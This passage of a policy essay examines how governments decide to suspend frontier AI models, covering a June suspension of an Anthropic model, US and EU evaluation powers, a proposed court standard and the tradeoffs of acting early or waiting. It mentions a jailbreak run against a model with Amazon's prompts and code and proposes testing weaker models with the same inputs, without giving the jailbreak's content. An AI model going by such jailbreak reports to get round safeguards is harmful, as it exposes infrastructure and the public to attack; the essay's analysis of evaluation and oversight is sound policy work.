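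The test questions need to stay secret, but the government could publish the rules for using the results, including how many runs it requires, what it compares a model with, who can challenge a finding and what follows from each result. Unless these rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the process would have prevented the June suspension. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that the public shouldn't have to accept important conclusions about AI on "institutional faith".

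The scheme is also less voluntary than it looks. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Lutnick imposed one on Anthropic by letter ten days after the president signed it. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the order's process. Lutnick's letter was the most drastic action available, yet Kessler said such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

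The European Union's AI Office has clearer powers to get evidence than AISI, which has to rely on vendors' cooperation. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. It can require safeguards if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the Union, and restrict or recall a model where necessary. But the Act doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so two officials with the same test results could reasonably reach different decisions.

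A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 would require much stronger evidence. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would be independent of both sides, and Lutnick's unexplained letter would have been useless as evidence. But the larger the possible loss, the less certain an official needs to be before acting. If a suspension costs 40 and would avert a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 4%. A court that also required proof that the catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse suspensions that were clearly worthwhile. The law would apply to Anthropic, so the company has an interest in a standard that the government can seldom meet.

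### Whether to act early or wait

The best argument for acting early is that the vendor usually holds the evidence. If officials must wait for proof, a vendor can keep its model on sale by being slow to provide it. An attack on a power grid or payment system could also do damage that no later decision would repair. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and fixed the problem or paused access. The pressure produced results. Within three weeks, Anthropic had a new classifier and had promised the government more access before future releases.

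These results don't show that the suspension was necessary. Anthropic had been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and nobody knows what a quieter request with a week's deadline would have achieved. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers still had access to the contested ability after the suspension, because they could use GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7. The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence.

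The argument for waiting is strongest when the missing evidence is quick to get. In June, the most useful test would have been to give Amazon's prompts and code to a few weaker public models and compare their answers with Fable 5's. The prompts were simple and the models were already on sale, so a government laboratory could probably have done this over a weekend. If the weaker models had failed, the case for a suspension would have been much stronger. If they had matched Fable 5, officials could have asked for a fix and left Fable 5 running while they tried the jailbreak on harder code.

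Officials have less reason to wait if the vendor won't let anyone run such a test. They can assume the worst about whatever the vendor could safely have shown them, and start with a narrow restriction that ends when the vendor allows the test.
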